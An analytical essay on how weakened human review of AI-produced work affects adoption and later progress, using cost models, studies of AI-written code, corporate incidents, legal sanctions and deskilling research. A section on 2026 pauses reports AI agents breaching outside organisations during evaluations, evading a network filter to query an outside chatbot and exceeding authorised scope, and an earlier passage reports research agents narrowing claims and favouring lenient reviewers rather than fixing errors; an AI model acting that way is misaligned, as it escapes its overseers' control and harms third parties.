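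The second experiment had no automatic score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own model use and a separate budget for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a leading conference. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

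The agents did all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, but they showed poor judgement. They dropped promising ideas after small tests, and one agent concluded from a few failed signals that no useful signal existed, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap".

AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting over. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewers. The detection formula assumes that somebody properly fixes every error the reviewer finds. These agents did not do that, so they would have gained little from a higher d.

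It's also unclear how good the AI reviewers were. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected every paper would have looked just as accurate. A reliable AI reviewer would be valuable because developers could use its verdicts to train AI to do better research.

Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some of the team, as they disclose, are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way. The experiment is decent evidence that these models couldn't replace researchers on such questions in mid-2026, but AI could still speed up research a great deal without replacing researchers.

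### Faster progress or more false results

Whether unchecked research speeds up progress depends largely on the cost of the next test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has 1,000 ideas for improving its models, of which 100 would work. It tries each in a small experiment, then tests the promising ones in large training runs. With careful checking, 80 of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones pass the small experiments. With careless checking, 20% of the bad ones pass.

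| Checking of small experiments | Good ideas passed | Bad ideas passed | Good ideas found in 100 large runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80 | 45 | 64 |
| Careless | 80 | 180 | 31 |

The careless company reports twice as many promising results but finds half as many improvements with the same 100 large runs. It would need about 208 runs to find 64 improvements. Generating ten times as many ideas wouldn't help, because the same share of those that pass would be good.

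If the second test needs few resources, the company can run it on everything that passes the first check and find all 80 good ideas, whether that check is careful or careless. Careless checking then only adds some extra tests, and the time it saves could easily outweigh them. Unchecked work should therefore speed up tasks such as making code run faster, but slow down research that needs large training runs.

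The company would probably notice the second problem, because it would be paying for large runs that kept failing. Errors in safety research may not produce such a warning. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) points out that in most fields, later experiments or real-world use expose errors that reviewers missed. If a company wrongly concludes that a powerful model is safe, it may release the model before anyone finds the mistake.

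## What accumulated errors do to later progress

If worse review brings AI into use sooner, the errors that reviewers miss remain in contracts, software and research results, and people have to deal with them later. If that takes enough work, worse review could hasten one milestone but delay the next.

### A stock of hidden errors

Naito gives a formula for how fast hidden errors arrive. In the terms of the contract example, it is:

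new hidden errors per month = V × (1 − p) × (1 − d)

V is the number of clauses the model drafts each month. Errors leave the stock when they surface, for example because a part fails and somebody reads the clause. If a share s of the hidden errors surfaces each month, then:

next month's stock = (1 − s) × this month's stock + V × (1 − p) × (1 − d)

Suppose the model drafts 1,000 clauses a month and gets 20% wrong, and the lawyer misses 10% of the bad ones. That adds 20 hidden errors a month. If 5% of hidden errors surface each month, their number levels off at 20 / 0.05 = 400, because at that point 20 surface each month and 20 are added.

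Now the volume triples to 3,000 a month, the model's error rate halves to 10%, and the share of errors the lawyer misses doubles to 20%. The inflow becomes 3,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 60 errors a month, three times as many as before. The table shows what happens next if each error costs the company 1,000 when it surfaces.

| Months after the change | Hidden errors | Errors surfacing per month | Cost of failures per new clause |
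|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 20 | 7 |
| 6 | 612 | 31 | 10 |
| 12 | 768 | 38 | 13 |
| 24 | 966 | 48 | 16 |
| 36 | 1,074 | 54 | 18 |
| Eventually | 1,200 | 60 | 20 |

Both before and after the change, 2% of clauses contain an uncaught error, and failures cost 20 per clause in the long run. But just after the change, the company is still paying for errors made when its business was much smaller, so failures seem to cost only 7 per clause. Part of the early gain therefore comes from delayed costs, and most of that part disappears within three years.

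A larger stock of errors doesn't necessarily slow progress, however. A company that produces three times as much and pays for three times as many failures still gains overall. Accumulated errors slow progress only if each one becomes more expensive, failures make people pull back, or nobody is left who can fix the errors. Naito adds that where errors do severe harm, people's tolerance depends on the number of serious failures, not the rate. The tripled inflow of errors would then matter even though the clauses are as good as before.

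It is easiest to study how quickly errors disappear in code. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran automatic code checkers before and after each of about 300,000 changes by AI assistants in more than 6,000 public projects. The changes introduced 484,366 issues, 89% of them "code smells", which make code harder to maintain. Of the issues the researchers tracked, 22.7% remained in the latest versions of the projects.

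More than three-quarters of the issues had gone, which suggests that errors in code get cleared fairly well. But the checkers detect only faults that they have rules for. An issue also counts as gone if somebody rewrote the code for another reason, so the figure doesn't measure how many faults people noticed.

Errors can also surface much less smoothly than in the table. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a bug in a fix that Microsoft released for some of its servers in July 2026. The bug remained in the system for more than three months until a certain kind of load made the servers lock up, and Outlook and Teams went down around the world in November.

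Microsoft blamed a later network change for exposing the older problem and said the outage had nothing to do with AI agents, according to IBTimes UK's *Senior Engineer Cites Reported 15-Hour Microsoft Outage*. The case shows that a single hidden fault can stay harmless for months and then affect nearly every customer at once, though it isn't evidence about AI work.

### Repair and tighter sign-off

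The clearest evidence that such debt can erase an early gain comes from *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), a study of 807 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. Development sped up at first, but the gain soon faded, while the code stayed more complex than before. The researchers estimate that the added complexity and extra code-checker warnings were a major cause of the later slowdown.

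That study covers older tools. At the customer-support software company that told its engineers to double their output, the gain from AI was still growing with use in April 2026. Newer models may write cleaner code, or they may be better at working with messy code.

Failures can also lead a company to tighten its rules. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported four severe incidents on Amazon's shopping site in a single week, including one that prevented customers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts that an internal document prepared for a meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Amazon removed the reference before the meeting.

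Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the infrastructure of Amazon's site, told staff that changes to its most important parts would face "controlled friction". NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems* says the new practices were temporary and targeted roughly 335 systems. The *Financial Times* also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denied this to Rogelberg (2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

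Amazon publicly denied reports that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It probably did slow down changes to its critical systems for a while, but it is unclear whether it tightened sign-off for AI work specifically. Amazon also said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. It said that in that one incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. So even by Amazon's account, someone acted on an AI's advice without checking it well enough.

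Amazon hasn't turned away from AI. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that by November the company had revised its guidelines to emphasise results for customers over how much AI its engineers use. One of its teams had also taken a new AI model from concept to public release in less than a week. Even if development of all 335 systems had stopped for 90 days, that would have delayed one part of one company by three months.

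The US law firm Morgan & Morgan is a less disputed example. In early 2025, in *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, its lawyers filed a motion in a federal court in Wyoming that cited nine cases, eight of which didn't exist. One lawyer had got them from the firm's AI tool, and the two others whose signatures were on the motion hadn't read it. The judge fined the three a total of $5,000. The firm warned its more than 1,000 lawyers that they could lose their jobs for citing invented cases. It told them to verify every case they found with AI, but didn't tell them to stop using it.

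Stricter checks may not reduce the use of AI much. IT Brew's *How Docusign is leaning in on AI (and code review and champions)* reports that AI helps create about three-quarters of the company's new code, according to its chief technology officer. Docusign's engineers are supposed to label AI-assisted changes and show that they tested the code before a colleague reviews it. They also make small deliberate changes to the code to see whether anything detects them, much like the planted errors that keep a reviewer alert. Docusign presents these rules as part of its plan for adopting AI, not as a response to a failure.

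Other software projects limit how much work comes in. According to the blog post *The Final Bottleneck*, the open-source project Pi automatically closes proposed changes unless they come from trusted contributors. This slows work down, as we would expect if worsening review delays transformative AI, but it may mostly keep out changes that nobody had time to read anyway.

### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

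In 2026, incidents also interrupted the training of leading AI models. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, on 3 September.

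Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September, this time more broadly, after an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal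 tests, according to Reuters.

In these accounts, the causes were agents that got past their limits and badly set up evaluations. None attributes a pause to reviewers who approved work without reading it. The pauses are therefore evidence that incidents can slow AI developers, even in a fierce race, but not that errors from weak review have done so. The August pause also lasted only two weeks, little more than a tenth of a doubling if time horizons double every four months.

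Errors from weak review could cause longer delays. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a flaw in AI-written research code can end up in a trained model. The company may never detect the flaw, and removing it would require retraining the model. Under the audits they propose, staff who can't explain work without help from AI would have to stop developing it until they can. This rule would, by design, delay AI research when review gets worse, but they know of no published scheme for leading AI companies that includes such a rule.

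### Courts, insurers and Article 14

Courts can also punish errors more severely. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines weren't enough to stop lawyers from citing invented cases, so she removed three lawyers from the case and referred them to the bar authorities. Such penalties should make lawyers more careful about citations.

But opposing lawyers already have good reason to look for invented citations, and they caught some in Sullivan & Cromwell's work. A real case that the AI has misread is harder to spot, and a badly drafted contract may never reach a court. Sanctions therefore mainly reduce errors that would soon be found, and do little to reduce the others that accumulate.

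Insurers could have a broader effect. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Exclusions like these would move losses back to the company that uses the AI.

In the cost model, a company that rubber-stamps its contracts and bears 200 of the 1,000 lost to each uncaught error starts using AI when its reliability reaches p = 0.48. Suppose an insurer had been paying another 400, at a premium that didn't depend on how well the company reviews, and now stops. The company then bears 600 per uncaught error. Its break-even reliability is now 0.81 with rubber-stamping but 0.75 with careful review, so careful review is worth paying for again. If errors halve every six months, a company that hadn't started using AI would wait about six months longer, but its contracts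 would be much better when it did start.

Catalini and colleagues want governments to achieve the same thing through liability rules. But these rules, like a guarantee, work only if the company can still pay when its errors are discovered.

The EU regulates oversight directly. Article 14 of its AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, understand their limits and notice when something goes wrong, and it says they should remain aware of automation bias. But Article 14 can't force anyone to slow down yet, because the EU has postponed the duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for the rest, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

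Its effect after that is hard to predict. Naito notes that rules like Article 14 rest on the assumption that reviewers can examine what they approve, however much of it there is. Bodkin and colleagues add that the Act is unclear about how much overseers have to understand. A company might therefore be able to comply with a nominal sign-off, as Cigna could when state laws required a doctor to review its denials.

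A rule requiring full-length reviews mostly causes delay if reviewers catch few errors, as with the tired lawyer in the cost model. To reduce hidden errors, regulators would have to test what reviewers catch, for example by planting errors.

### Losing the people who can review

People may lose the skill to review carefully before failures or regulators push companies to go back to it. The previous two routes assume that companies can still go back. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before and after their four Polish centres introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

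That is a relative fall of about a fifth. A similar loss would cut a lawyer's detection rate from 0.90 to about 0.71. But the study was observational, so differences in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall. It also can't show whether the doctors would have recovered after a few weeks without AI.

Beginners who use AI may never learn to review its work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomised experiments in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Bodkin and colleagues report that those with AI ended up worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and debugging, and on average didn't work significantly faster. Reviewers of AI-written code need to be good at reading code and debugging above all. But the experiments tested people soon after they first used the library, so they are weak evidence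 about developers who use AI for years and keep learning.

Catalini and colleagues turn this concern into a hypothesis about the whole economy, which they call the "missing junior loop". Junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, so if AI does the routine work, there will be fewer experts later. Their equation for the growth of expertise is:

growth of S = δ × T_e^γ × (T_m + σ × T_sim)^(1 − γ) − f × S

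S is the stock of expertise. T_e is time spent on education, T_m is time spent on real work that AI could take over, and T_sim is time spent on simulated practice. σ is the quality of the simulation, from 0 to 1, and γ is the importance of theory relative to practice. δ sets how fast people learn, and f is the share of expertise lost each year as people forget or retire.

The authors don't estimate these values, so the ones here are invented. Suppose γ = 0.3, f = 5%, and people lose 80% of their former practice to AI. New expertise then forms at 0.2^0.7 = 32% of the old rate. The stock of expertise falls slowly, to about 85% of its old level after five years, 73% after ten, and eventually 32%. If people replace half of the lost practice with simulations that are half as good as real work, the stock eventually settles at 53%.

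In the model, the cost of verification is inversely proportional to expertise, so it would be about 18% higher after five years. On these numbers, the missing junior loop hardly matters for milestones expected before 2030. It could matter a lot for those expected in the 2040s, but only if AI still can't do the reviewing by then.

Some evidence suggests that the loop has begun to break. Catalini and colleagues cite research on falling demand for entry-level workers in jobs that AI can partly do. In an August 2026 update of that research, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The hypothesis also requires that the missing juniors would have become good reviewers and that nobody trains them in another way. It will take years to find out whether both are true.

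A company can also lose its understanding of its own systems while its staff stay just as skilled. Hindustan Times' *The big Microsoft outage, AI and a comprehension debt* uses "comprehension debt" for a situation in which no engineer fully understands a system when it fails in a new way. In a survey by TestMu AI, a testing company with an interest in the problem, 81% of software teams admitted to merging AI-generated code they didn't fully understand. Only 13% had a plan for responding to errors from it, according to TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code*.

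This kind of debt can build up much faster than the loss of experts, and it may already affect AI companies. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who believes that researchers are losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of work that models do. He says he barely looks at raw code. A company in this position might find bugs more slowly when a training run fails, unless its models can find them.

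### Why the debt may stay affordable

The best reason to expect little delay is that better AI could repair the errors of earlier AI. One security risk that Liu and colleagues describe was a command that GitHub Copilot had written unsafely. A developer later removed it with Copilot's help. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the best AI reviewer found 64% of the bugs that people had missed. If a tool found the same share of the 1,200 hidden errors in the contract example, about 430 would remain, close to the 400 the company started with.

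Waiting for such a tool makes sense for minor errors. If 5% of the remaining hidden errors surface each month, 46% surface within a year. Over a year's wait, an error that would do 100 units of damage on surfacing therefore does 46 on average, and one that would do 1,000 does 460. Most of the issues that Liu and colleagues found were code smells, which a company can often leave until a better model cleans them up. The company should look for serious errors now if it can tell where they are likely to be.

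Some errors are also difficult or impossible to correct. Govind Rammurthy, who runs the security company eScan, told Hindustan Times that the problem is irreversibility rather than speed and scale. A company can fix its own code at any time, but a supplier may refuse to reopen a signed contract if the faulty clause is in its favour, and a patient can't undo a missed diagnosis.

People have adopted many technologies despite frequent faults, which gives the optimists some support. *The Final Bottleneck* describes how, when textile factories took over from individual weavers, a weaver no longer answered for a bad piece of cloth and the factory just replaced it. The post suggests that faulty software may come to be handled the same way, although its author dislikes the prospect.

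Cars did far more harm and still transformed the economy. According to US government figures, deaths per mile driven fell by more than four-fifths between 1921 and 1972, but people drove so much more that annual deaths roughly quadrupled, to more than 54,000. As in the contract example, the growth in volume outweighed the fall in the rate.

Buyers could see a flaw in a piece of cloth, and everyone could see a car crash, so engineers, insurers and regulators could learn from each crash and make the next car safer. If nobody reads a flawed contract clause for five years, however, the company may sign thousands more like it before it discovers the problem.
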